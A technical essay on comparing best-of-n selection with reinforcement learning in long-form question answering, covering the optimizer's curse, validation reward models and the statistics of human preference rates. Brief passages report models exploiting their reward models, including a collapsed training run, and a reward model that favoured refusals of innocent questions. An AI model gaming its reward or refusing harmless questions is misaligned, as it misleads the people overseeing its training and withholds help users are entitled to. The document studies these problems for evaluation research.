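Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment at DeepMind in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their 280-billion-parameter model, GopherCite, backs each answer with a single verbatim quotation. The team had no human demonstrations, so it prompted an existing model for answers, asked people which ones were good, and trained a supervised model on those. This starting model therefore imitates machine-written answers that people approved.

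GopherCite also works without browsing, by passing the question to Google Search and reading the results. When it generates several answers, it works through the documents in turn, and a 7B reward model trained on about 33,000 rated pairs picks one answer. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation fully supported it. The table shows the share of answers that passed both tests, on 121 questions from ELI5 and 115 from Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly short factual questions.

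| System | ELI5 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 36% | 50% |
| Reinforcement-learned model, one answer | 46% | 61% |
| Supervised model, best-of-64 | 58% | 80% |
| Reinforcement-learned model with best-of-n | 67% (n = 16) | 75% (n = 64) |

In GopherCite, as in WebGPT, best-of-n improved on the supervised model by more than reinforcement learning did. GopherCite never chooses which sites to visit, so an unpredictable browsing environment can't fully explain best-of-n's advantage. But more attempts still meant more documents, so best-of-n may have benefited partly from choosing among sources after seeing them.

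The results for combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n are less clear. Menick and colleagues write that the supervised model does better once both models use best-of-n, as in WebGPT. That is true of their short answers, but on ELI5 the reinforcement-learned model was ahead for every number of candidates they tried. Both leads are uncertain because the 90% confidence intervals extend about 6 or 7 points either side of each figure. The team also reported n = 16 on ELI5 because it had worked best, which slightly favours that system.

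If the ELI5 result is real, the reward model's training data may explain the difference from WebGPT. Menick and colleagues repeatedly collected ratings of their latest models' answers and trained new reward models on them, so their reward model had probably been trained on more answers from reinforcement-learning models than OpenAI's had. Menick and colleagues suggest that the result was reversed on Natural Questions because reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied and had focused on ELI5 questions.

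The advantage on ELI5 also almost vanished when raters compared the models' answers with Reddit's. They preferred the reinforcement-learned model with best-of-n 42.9% of the time, and the supervised one 41.7%. Both rates are far below WebGPT's 69%, but the tests are not comparable. Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link and was of moderate length, which made the human answers stronger. They also left GopherCite's quotations in place, and their raters often chose based more on structure than content.

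#### Using the score to decline a question

A reward model can also help decide whether to answer. Menick and colleagues set a minimum score, below which GopherCite replies "I don't know". When it attempted 70% of the ELI5 questions, the share of attempted answers that passed both tests rose from 67% to 80%. Out of 100 questions, that means 14 bad answers instead of 33, but also about 11 fewer good ones. The reward score worked better for deciding when to answer than the probability the language model assigned to its answer.

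Unlike best-of-n, a minimum score requires comparing scores across questions. GopherCite's reward model was also trained to predict whether a single answer would pass both tests, which may be why one threshold worked for every question.

As with WebGPT, GopherCite's answers could be supported and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters judged the answer plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, 59% of its answers were rated plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative.

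### Has the ordering held?

The finding that people prefer optimised answers to behaviour-cloned ones has mostly held up, provided the reward model is good, but their preference for best-of-n over reinforcement learning has not proved general.

DeepMind's next dialogue system, Sparrow, used both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), raters compared its replies with those of two simpler versions on 200 opening messages, half of them ELI5 questions. Choosing the best of eight replies improved preference rates for prompted, supervised and reinforcement-learned models, and the strongest system combined it with reinforcement learning. The paper calls the two methods complementary, whereas in WebGPT, adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n had made almost no difference.

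Unlike WebGPT, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that reinforcement learning did better than best-of-n. Crowdworkers compared answers to 805 general instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. They preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers 55% of the time, best-of-1024 answers 51% and the supervised model's 44%. Best-of-16 did as well as best-of-1024, so best-of-n did not fall behind for lack of attempts. The answers were much shorter than WebGPT's, and the model did not search for anything, which removes one possible advantage of many attempts. Length may also have inflated both methods' gains over the supervised model, because the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers. Best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length from 278 to 570 characters, and reinforcement learning lengthened answers too.

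Human-judged studies from 2025 and 2026 rarely compare best-of-n with other methods. Most compare a reinforcement-learned model with the model it started from. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), annotators preferred the trained model on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%, with the rest ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the trained model 71%. This is higher than WebGPT's 58%, but it comes from majority verdicts, which tend to exaggerate weak preferences among individual labellers. The paper treats the test as a small diagnostic check.

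*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could improve or worsen answers, depending on the reward model. Four of its authors rated answers to 150 prompts, a third of them from ELI5, without knowing which model had written each answer. The starting model, which already followed instructions well, averaged 3.21 out of 5. Reinforcement learning with a small scorer that compares each answer with a reference raised the average to 3.36. Using a general-purpose reward model instead lowered it to 2.55, because the average answer grew from 194 to 710 words. GPT-4 nevertheless rated that model highest among the reinforcement-learned models. Supervised training on the datasets' own answers produced the lowest human rating, 1.93, which is another reason to be careful about which model serves as the baseline.

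In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people rank full research reports from three systems from best to worst. The starting model's average rank was 2.72, compared with 2.41 after reinforcement learning with one reward for the whole report and 1.84 after reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each section. These averages add up to 6.97, whereas strict rankings of three reports would give exactly 6, so annotators could presumably give tied reports the worse rank. The order still suggests that a single score for a long report is a weak training signal, which may be part of why reinforcement learning did poorly in WebGPT.

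Xu, Hao and colleagues tested best-of-8 only with an automatic judge. Best-of-8 beat reinforcement learning with a single reward on one language model and lost to it narrowly on two others. The judge was the same Gemini model that had supplied the training rewards, so these results are weak evidence about what people would prefer.

Commercial developers publish even less on this question. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), human raters preferred the reinforcement-learned Beam model to GLM 5.2, a competitor, 56.3% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in many other ways. The report also describes an earlier training run that collapsed when the model learned to exploit its reward model.

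The most recent human evidence on best-of-n comes from creative writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025), a reward model selected among edited paragraphs, and professional writers' judgements agreed with it. *StoryAlign* (2026) used a design that would also suit long-form question answering. A language model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked all 16. Each reward model then picked one story per premise, and the pick that people had ranked higher won. The paper's own reward models picked the worse story in fewer than 30% of these contests, so how much best-of-n helps depends heavily on the reward model. Once people have ranked every candidate, researchers can test any reward model at any n up to 16 without collecting new judgements.

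## How well did a second reward model predict those preferences?

The second model's predictions were close to people's choices for answers picked from up to 64 candidates. Nakano and colleagues trained a second 175B reward model on separate comparisons and used it only to score the answers the first had selected. The human check covered only one language model, though, and the two reward models were similar enough that they may have made some of the same mistakes.

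### Why the selecting model can't grade its own choices

A reward model's score reflects both the quality of an answer and the model's error. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring answer, so it tends to select answers that the model scored too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens whenever people choose between options using noisy estimates. On average the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased before the choice.

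The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true value is no higher than that option's. So the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own true value. The best option's difference averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for the size of this bias. If all the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high by an average of 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The bias shrinks when the options differ more. With three options, it falls from 0.85 when they are equally good to 0.22 when their true values are 1 apart.

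Some of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves:

real share of the lead = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error vary equally, half of the winner's lead over an average answer is real.

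Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, which removes the bias if done correctly. Training already shrinks a reward model's scores somewhat, because the loss penalizes overconfidence. But shrinking them correctly requires knowing how large the errors are among the highest-scoring answers, which is what developers are trying to find out.

Scoring the winner again can help when a generative judge's scores vary from run to run. Shah and Li (2026) prove in *Holdout Best-of-N* that if a judge scores each answer several times and all the scores are used to choose the winner, no formula based on those scores alone can give an unbiased estimate of the winner's expected score in every case. One fresh score for the winner gives an unbiased estimate. WebGPT's reward model was a classifier, which gives the same answer the same score every time, so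 the fresh score had to come from a different model.

Nakano and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they used to train the validation model. If they used the 5,500 they held back from the main reward models, the validation model was probably a little less accurate than those models. They found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, so training on a third as many would lower accuracy by nearly 3 points. Errors unrelated to the selection tend to average out over many questions, which makes the lower accuracy matter less.

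### Estimating the score of a best-of-n answer

The goal is to estimate the average validation score of the answer that the selecting model picks from n candidates. The obvious method is to draw n answers, have the selecting model pick one, record that answer's validation score and repeat. For n = 64, each recorded score requires 64 answers.

Nakano and colleagues instead draw a larger batch of N answers to the question and average over every possible group of n within it. Nobody has to list the groups. Sort the answers by the selecting model's score, from S₁ (lowest) to S_N (highest). Answer Sᵢ wins a group only if the group contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then Sᵢ wins C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) groups. The estimate is therefore

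V(n) = Σ [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] × (validation score of Sᵢ), summed from i = n to N

The weights add up to 1, because every group has exactly one winner.

Suppose that N = 4 and that the validation scores, in the selecting model's order, are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6.

| Rank by selecting model | Validation score | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
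| 1 (lowest) | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.6 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimate** | | **0.50** | **0.67** | **0.675** | **0.60** |

For n = 2, the sum is 0.4 × 1/6 + 0.9 × 2/6 + 0.6 × 3/6, or 0.67. The estimate falls at n = 4 because the answer that the selecting model scores highest gets only the second-highest score from the validation model. A fall on one question means little because the n = 4 estimate depends on a single answer, but a fall in the average over many questions would suggest that n was too large.

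The estimate is unbiased because the answers are independent draws from the same model, so any group of n picked without looking at the scores behaves like n fresh draws. *OrderGrad* (2026) proves this as a lemma for a similar estimator. Each group's winner therefore has the same expected validation score as the winner among n fresh draws. Averaging over groups preserves that expectation even though the groups overlap heavily, because the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations even when the terms depend on one another.

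Overlap between the groups limits the savings. The estimator uses all 635,376 possible groups of four from 64 answers, rather than splitting the answers into 16 separate groups. But if the validation scores were unrelated to rank, the result would only be as precise as about 27 independent winners, compared with 16 for the separate groups. The same 64 answers can also be used for every other n up to 64. When n equals N, there is only one group, so the method saves nothing and a precise estimate requires many questions.

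The formula assumes that no two answers have the same selecting score. Ties are rare with a classifier reward model but common with a judge that grades from 1 to 5. Shah and Li give tied answers the average of their weights, because otherwise the result would depend on the arbitrary order in which the computer lists them.

Any other measure of the answers can replace the validation score in the formula. Gao and colleagues used the same estimator with a large reward model in place of people. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended it to cases where only one answer per question has a real outcome, such as a human rating. They predict outcomes for the other answers and use the observed ones to correct the predictions. With large samples, the estimates are valid even if the predictions are poor. The estimates become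 noisier as n grows, because few of the rated answers resemble the ones that best-of-n would pick. Their experiments used simulated data and school mathematics problems, not long answers.

### How close the predictions were

Nakano and colleagues plotted the validation model's predictions alongside how often people preferred the 175B model's best-of-n answers to single answers from the same behaviour-cloned model. The plot covers n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 and shows uncertainty as ±1 standard error. They concluded that the validation model predicted human preference well over this range. The only measured rate they state as a number is the 68% at n = 64.

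Only three of the points are informative, because best-of-1 is the behaviour-cloned model itself, so both rates at n = 1 are 50% by definition. A small gap in percentage points can also mean a sizeable error in the predicted gain. If the validation model had predicted 71% at n = 64, the two curves would still look close, but the predicted gain in log-odds would be about a fifth too high.

The plot also doesn't show what the selecting model's own scores would have predicted. If those predictions had matched the human results equally well, the second model would have been unnecessary at these values of n, but if they had been far too high, the plot would have been much stronger evidence for using a second model.

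Nakano and colleagues call the validation model a good predictor only when reinforcement learning is not used, and they don't show how well it did on answers from models trained with it. They also expected the validation model to overestimate human preference once n was large enough. Although it doesn't select answers, it can overrate the same ones as the model that does. Like the padded answers in the earlier invented example, these would be selected more often as n grew, even if they were too rare to notice at n = 64.

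### Averaging scores or averaging probabilities

A preference rate is an average of votes, so the matching prediction is an average of probabilities. Averaging the scores first and converting the result to a probability gives a different number, because a large lead can raise the average score a lot but can't raise a probability above 100%. Suppose best-of-n leads by 3 points on half the questions and trails by 1 point on the other half. The average lead is 1 point, which converts to a preference of 73%. Converting each lead first gives 95% and 27%, which average 61%.

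Nakano and colleagues took the expected validation score for each question and averaged over questions to get an overall score on the log-odds scale. They don't describe how they converted this score into the percentages on the plot. The natural way is to subtract the average score at n = 1 from the average at n and apply the Bradley–Terry formula. The subtraction leaves only differences in score, which are safe to average over questions.

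How much this matters depends on how widely the leads vary. If they follow a bell curve with an average of 0.75, averaging the scores gives a predicted preference of 68% whatever the spread. Averaging the probabilities gives 65% if the standard deviation is 1 and 61% if it is 2. Averaging scores therefore overstates the preference for a bell curve like this, but a few very large losses could make it understate the preference instead.

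If Nakano and colleagues did convert the averages, part of the agreement with people could be luck, because a validation model that understated the gains would look accurate if the averaging overstated them by the same amount. A simple fix is to draw extra answers as a baseline, convert the difference between each candidate and each baseline answer to a probability, and only then average the probabilities, using the same weights as before.

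### Do the two models make the same mistakes?

Separate training data removes errors that come from the particular comparisons the selecting model saw, but not errors the two models share for other reasons. WebGPT's reward models started from the behaviour-cloned model, so the two 175B reward models shared pretraining and demonstrations. Their comparisons also came from the same pool of labellers.

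The table shows how shared errors affect the calculated gain of best-of-n over a single answer. The calculation assumes that quality and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two reward models are equally noisy.

| n | Gain by the selecting model's scores | True gain | Gain by validation scores, independent errors | Gain by validation scores, errors correlated at 0.5 |
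|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.49 |

The validation model estimates the gain correctly if its errors are independent of the first model's, but it removes only half of the exaggeration if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Shah and Li saw the same problem when they simulated a judge whose repeated scores shared some of their error. True quality ranged from 0 to 1, and scores that weren't used to select the winners overstated the winners' quality by 0.06 when the correlation was 0.1 and by 0.31 when it was 0.8.

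In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether shared pretraining causes such errors. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each copy, again varying only the seed. On ordinary test pairs, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

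In best-of-n selection, each reward model gave the highest scores to the answers it picked. Reward models from the same pretrained copy scored those answers lower, and reward models from other copies scored them significantly lower still. This gap remained in larger models. Two reward models from different copies also picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues apply this finding to a 2022 experiment that resembled WebGPT's. In it, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, used one for reinforcement learning and measured the results with the other. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the experiment may have understated how far the trained model exploited its reward model's errors, because both reward models had the same pretraining data. The same concern applies to WebGPT, but the size of the effect may differ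 because WebGPT's two reward models learned from different comparisons, which should have made their errors less alike than those of Eisenstein's reward models, which all learned from the same comparisons.

WebGPT's human results are the best evidence that its shared errors were small. If the validation model had badly overrated the selected answers, its predictions should have been well above the measured preferences, unless some other error hid the difference. This evidence only covers values of n up to 64.

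The human results can't reveal the labellers' own mistakes. If the labellers were too easily swayed by convincing references, both reward models would learn that bias, and the validation model would still predict the labellers' choices correctly.

A second reward model can expose a serious mistake in the first if it doesn't make the same mistake. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A reward model that wasn't used in the training penalised the same refusals.

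### Using the validation score in place of people

After checking the validation model against people, Nakano and colleagues used its scores to study how performance depended on the number of demonstrations, the size of the model and the number of answers drawn. Many of the differences were so small that measuring them with people would have taken a lot of labor. For example, doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13, which corresponds to a preference of 53%. Distinguishing that from 50% by two standard errors would take about 950 human comparisons, or about 160 hours of work at 10 minutes each.

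The human check used one behaviour-cloned model and varied only n, while these experiments compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. A validation model that ranks one model's answers well could still misjudge the difference between two models, for instance by scoring the more fluent one too highly. The questions in the check also came almost entirely from ELI5, so it gives little reason to trust the scores on other kinds of question.

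Shared errors could also have biased the comparison of model sizes. Each WebGPT system used a selecting model of the same size as the model that wrote the answers. The 175B system's selecting model therefore had the same starting point as the 175B validation model, while the 13B system's did not. If a shared starting point inflates scores, as it did in Eisenstein's experiments, the validation model's scores would have been biased towards the 175B system. OpenAI's estimate of how to divide computing power between larger models and more answers would then give too much to larger models. OpenAI could have tested this directly by asking people to compare 13B best-of-16 answers with single 175B answers, which need nearly as much computation.

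## How uncertain is a measured preference rate?

With 400 independent comparisons, a preference rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so its 95% interval extends about 5 points on either side. Many real experiments are less certain because some of their comparisons share a question or a labeller. Reward model scores can narrow the interval, but in tests on chat answers they typically replaced only 5% to 25% of the human labels.

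### What precision costs

The standard error estimates how much a measured rate would vary if researchers repeated the experiment with a fresh sample. If every comparison has a winner and the comparisons are independent,

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / m]

where p is the preference rate and m is the number of comparisons. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons. The table shows the cost for rates near 50%, at the 10 minutes per comparison that WebGPT's labellers needed.

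| Standard error | Comparisons | Hours of labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 17 |
| 2.5 points | 400 | 67 |
| 1 point | 2,500 | 417 |
| 0.5 points | 10,000 | 1,667 |

Counting ties as half a win makes the standard error smaller, because a fixed score of 0.5 varies less than a win or a loss. If t is the share of ties,

standard error = √[(p(1 − p) − t/4) / m]

If ties count as half a win and the preference rate is 50%, 2,500 comparisons with 20% ties give a standard error of 0.89 percentage points, compared with 1 point under the binomial formula, which assumes no ties. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that Meta used the binomial formula in its Llama 3 report even where answers could earn partial credit, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

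Leaving out ties can raise a preference rate without strengthening the evidence that one system is better. Suppose a system wins 58% of 400 comparisons, loses 22% and ties 20%. Its preference rate is 68% if ties count as half and 72.5% if they are left out. Leaving them out also reduces the sample to 320 comparisons, so the result is about eight standard errors from 50% either way.

### Comparisons that share a question or a labeller

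Five comparisons on one question are less informative than five on different questions, because a system that handles the question badly may lose all five. Miller's correction adds a term to the variance for each pair of comparisons in the same group, equal to the product of their deviations from the overall average. If all groups have k comparisons, and r is the correlation between comparisons in the same group, the correction multiplies the variance by about

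1 + (k − 1)r

With five comparisons on each of 100 questions and a correlation of 0.2 between comparisons on the same question, the variance grows by a factor of 1.8, so the 500 comparisons give about as much precision as 280 independent ones. Miller applied the correction to three benchmarks with groups of related questions, and the standard errors grew by factors of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05.

Shared labellers can add more uncertainty than shared questions, since each labeller usually judges many pairs. Suppose ten people judge 250 pairs each, and any two verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.02, perhaps because some people value concise answers more than others. The variance is then six times what it would be if all the verdicts were independent, and the standard error rises from 1 point to 2.4. Collecting more comparisons from the same ten people could not bring it below 2.2 points,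 but hiring more labellers could. This correction is necessary only for claims about people in general rather than about those ten.

If some comparisons share a question and others share a labeller, the correction should include every pair of comparisons that shares either. Another method is to resample whole groups of data many times and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples by question, keeping all paraphrases of a question together.

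Miller also divides the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. Drawing more answers per question reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and drawing more can cut it by at most two thirds in total. So using each question once is best when the number of human comparisons is fixed. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model being evaluated and can increase the variance between questions.

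### Do overlapping error bars show agreement?

The error bars on WebGPT's plot of predicted and measured preferences extend one standard error each way, so they contain the true value only about 68% of the time. A 95% interval would need 1.96 standard errors. If WebGPT's predictions were exactly right and its three informative measurements were independent, at least one of the three bars would still miss the prediction about two-thirds of the time. A small miss is therefore weak evidence against the validation model.

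Overlapping error bars are weak evidence that a predicted preference rate matches the measured one. Suppose the two rates are independent, each has a standard error of 2 points, and the bars extend one standard error each way. The bars overlap whenever the rates are less than 4 points apart, but the difference between the rates has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the bars just touch, the 95% interval for the true difference runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points. Less data makes the bars longer and overlap more likely, so a small experiment would seem to confirm almost any prediction.

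An equivalence test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the difference is small. It has three steps:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin, meaning the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
2. Calculate the difference between the predicted and measured rates, and its standard error.
3. Conclude that the rates agree if the 90% interval for the difference (1.645 standard errors either side) lies entirely within the margin.

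The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for whether the prediction is too high and one for whether it is too low. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the observed difference is 1 point. With a standard error of 1 point, the interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6 and the prediction passes. With a standard error of 2.5 points, it runs from −3.1 to 5.1 and the test is inconclusive.

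The margin should depend on the decision. A developer who needs to distinguish a system with a 68% preference rate from one with a 65% rate can't use a validation model that might be off by 5 points. Tight margins require many comparisons. The table shows how many are needed for an 80% chance of passing when the prediction is exactly right, assuming rates near 50% and predictions with no sampling error of their own.

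| Margin | Comparisons | Hours of labelling |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 860 | 143 |
| ±3 points | 2,380 | 397 |
| ±2 points | 5,350 | 892 |

Researchers can reduce these numbers by having the reward model score the same pairs that people judge. They then subtract the predicted probability from the human vote on each pair and test the average difference, which removes some of the random variation from the choice of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses paired comparisons and fixed equivalence bounds in this way, along with a null test on two samples from the same model. The null test would also suit a validation reward model, which should predict a preference close to 50% when given two batches of answers from the behaviour-cloned model.

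### What adds uncertainty to the prediction?

The reward model's prediction has its own errors. It depends on which questions the researchers chose, which answers the systems happened to write, and which comparisons and random seed went into training the reward model. If these sources are independent,

variance of the prediction = V(questions)/Q + V(answers)/(QK) + V(models)/R

where Q is the number of questions, K is the number of answers drawn from each system per question, and R is the number of separately trained reward models. Suppose the standard deviations are 20 points between questions, 20 between answers and 2 between reward models. With 100 questions, one answer and one reward model, the standard error is 3.5 points. Using 10,000 questions reduces it only to 2.0, but adding four more reward models then brings it down to 0.9.

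WebGPT used a single validation model, so the uncertainty band around its predictions could not include the variation between reward models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks scored by a language model, where adding items reduces sampling error but not the error due to the judge.

This third source can be large. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer the same 500 everyday questions and ranked the models with two reward models. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward model agreed less well with people than the other, so the disagreement reflects a difference in quality as well as chance differences in training. But a narrow interval calculated from either reward model's scores would not have revealed the disagreement.

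*CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, to differences between judges. That figure is for the absolute scores of single systems. The share may be lower for preference rates, because a judge's harshness cancels out in a comparison if it is the same for both systems.

A generative judge's verdicts can also change from run to run. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a fixed version of a judge, run at temperature zero on identical inputs, still varied enough to reverse close verdicts. Reruns reveal this noise but not the judge's consistent errors, so *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty. It projects that averaging several judges would reduce the variance more than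 any other single change, but averaging can't remove errors that all the judges share.

### Combining a few labels with many scores

Researchers don't have to choose between expensive labels and biased scores. They can score a large set of pairs, have people judge a random subset, and use the subset to correct the scores:

estimate = average score of all pairs + average of (human vote − score) on the labelled pairs

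The score here is the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer the first system. Suppose it averages 71% over 10,000 pairs. On 400 labelled pairs, the score averages 70%, but people preferred the first system 66% of the time. The correction is −4 points, which lowers the estimate from 71% to 67%.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) introduced this idea to language evaluation under its older statistical name, control variates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a general method for calculating confidence intervals that are valid however poor the predictions are. But the labelled pairs must be a random sample of the pairs in question, so a correction measured on best-of-4 answers could be wrong for best-of-64 answers.

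Valid intervals can still be wide. *PPI++* (2023) notes that with inaccurate predictions, the original method can do worse than the human labels alone, and solves this by giving the scores a weight λ:

estimate = average human vote + λ × (average score of all pairs − average score of the labelled pairs)

A weight of 0 ignores the scores, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. If the number of scored pairs is unlimited, the variance per label is

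Var(vote) − 2λ Cov(vote, score) + λ² Var(score)

which is smallest when λ = Cov(vote, score) / Var(score). The variance is then (1 − ρ²) times that of the human votes alone, where ρ is the correlation between votes and scores. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves a quarter of the labels, and saving half takes a correlation of 0.71. For a calibrated reward model the best weight is 1, while overconfident scores need a smaller one.

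A different correction uses the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating how often the judge is right when the human verdict is positive (sensitivity, q₁) and when it is negative (specificity, q₀). For preferences, these are the pairs where people chose the first system and those where they chose the second:

estimate = (judge's preference rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

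Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples this estimate has a larger variance than the original prediction-powered estimate. They also showed that for yes-or-no verdicts, the version with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset. If it were equally likely to be wrong whichever answer people preferred, it would estimate a preference rate of only 57% for a system that people prefer 68% of the time. The table compares the standard errors of methods that correct this bias, assuming a true rate of 50%, 400 human labels and unlimited verdicts from this judge.

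| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.5 points |
| Judge's verdicts with a weight of 1 | 2.8 points |
| Judge's verdicts with the best weight (0.37) | 2.3 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 6.3 points |

Only the weighted method improves on ignoring the judge, and the gain is small. With a weight of 1, verdicts help only if the judge agrees with people more than 75% of the time. WebGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so at that weight even a second person's verdicts would make the estimate worse. Correcting by sensitivity and specificity does worst here because dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1, here 0.37, magnifies the errors. This correction can be useful when the labels come from a different comparison with a different preference rate, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in both comparisons.

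### How many labels can scores save?

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the saving for preference rates between pairs of language models, counting ties as half. They used three reward models and GPT-4, and fine-tuned two of the reward models on existing human votes, excluding votes that involved the model under test. The table gives the average share of labels saved, with unlimited scoring.

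| Scorer | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

The best result would reduce the 417 hours needed for a one-point standard error to about 313. Zhou and colleagues used repeated resampling to confirm that the formula predicts the real saving well, so a developer can estimate ρ from a small labelled sample and predict the saving before collecting the remaining labels. The correction is worth making even when it saves few labels, because using model scores without human labels gave a large error, including with the fine-tuned Skywork model.

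The saving is smaller if scored pairs are limited. If m pairs are labelled and another M are scored but not labelled, the fraction of labels saved is ρ² × M/(M + m). At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the saving would be 23% if M were ten times m, and 12.5% if they were equal. This matters for best-of-64, where each scored pair requires 65 answers.

Disagreement between labellers also limits how many labels a metric can save, because no metric can predict the random part of a vote. Chaganty and colleagues found that when labellers judged the correctness of answers to search questions, their disagreement contributed about as much variance as real differences between answers, so even a perfect metric could have saved only about half the labels. The metrics available at the time saved 7% to 13% on these answers and on news summaries.

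For preferences, the same limit can be calculated from how often two labellers agree. If they agree on a share A of pairs, and the preference rate is near 50% with no ties, the best possible predictor reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction 2A − 1. With WebGPT's 73% agreement, the maximum reduction is 46%. For a given agreement rate, this limit doesn't depend on the mixture of easy and hard pairs, unlike the ceiling on accuracy.

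Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a more general limit of one half. It applies to any unbiased estimate that combines a judge's verdicts with a random sample of human ones, under these assumptions:

- Both kinds of verdict are yes or no, and the estimate doesn't use the content of the questions.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

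The second assumption, that the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, makes most sense when both do the same task, such as answering multiple-choice questions. In preference tests, success means winning a comparison, which depends on the opponent. If people prefer a system 52% of the time and the judge agrees with them on 68% of pairs, the assumption fails and the theorem sets no limit. Saving more than half would still be difficult in practice, because at a preference rate of 50%, a judge whose mistakes favour neither side would have to agree with people on more than 85% of pairs.

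On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts could save nearly half the labels for some models, far more than the 11.9% average that Zhou and colleagues found. How the two studies grouped comparisons may explain part of the difference. Dorner and colleagues pooled each model's comparisons with all its opponents, and a judge can predict many of those votes just by recognising weak opponents. Zhou and colleagues took one pair of models at a time, which is closer to comparing best-of-n with its own baseline.

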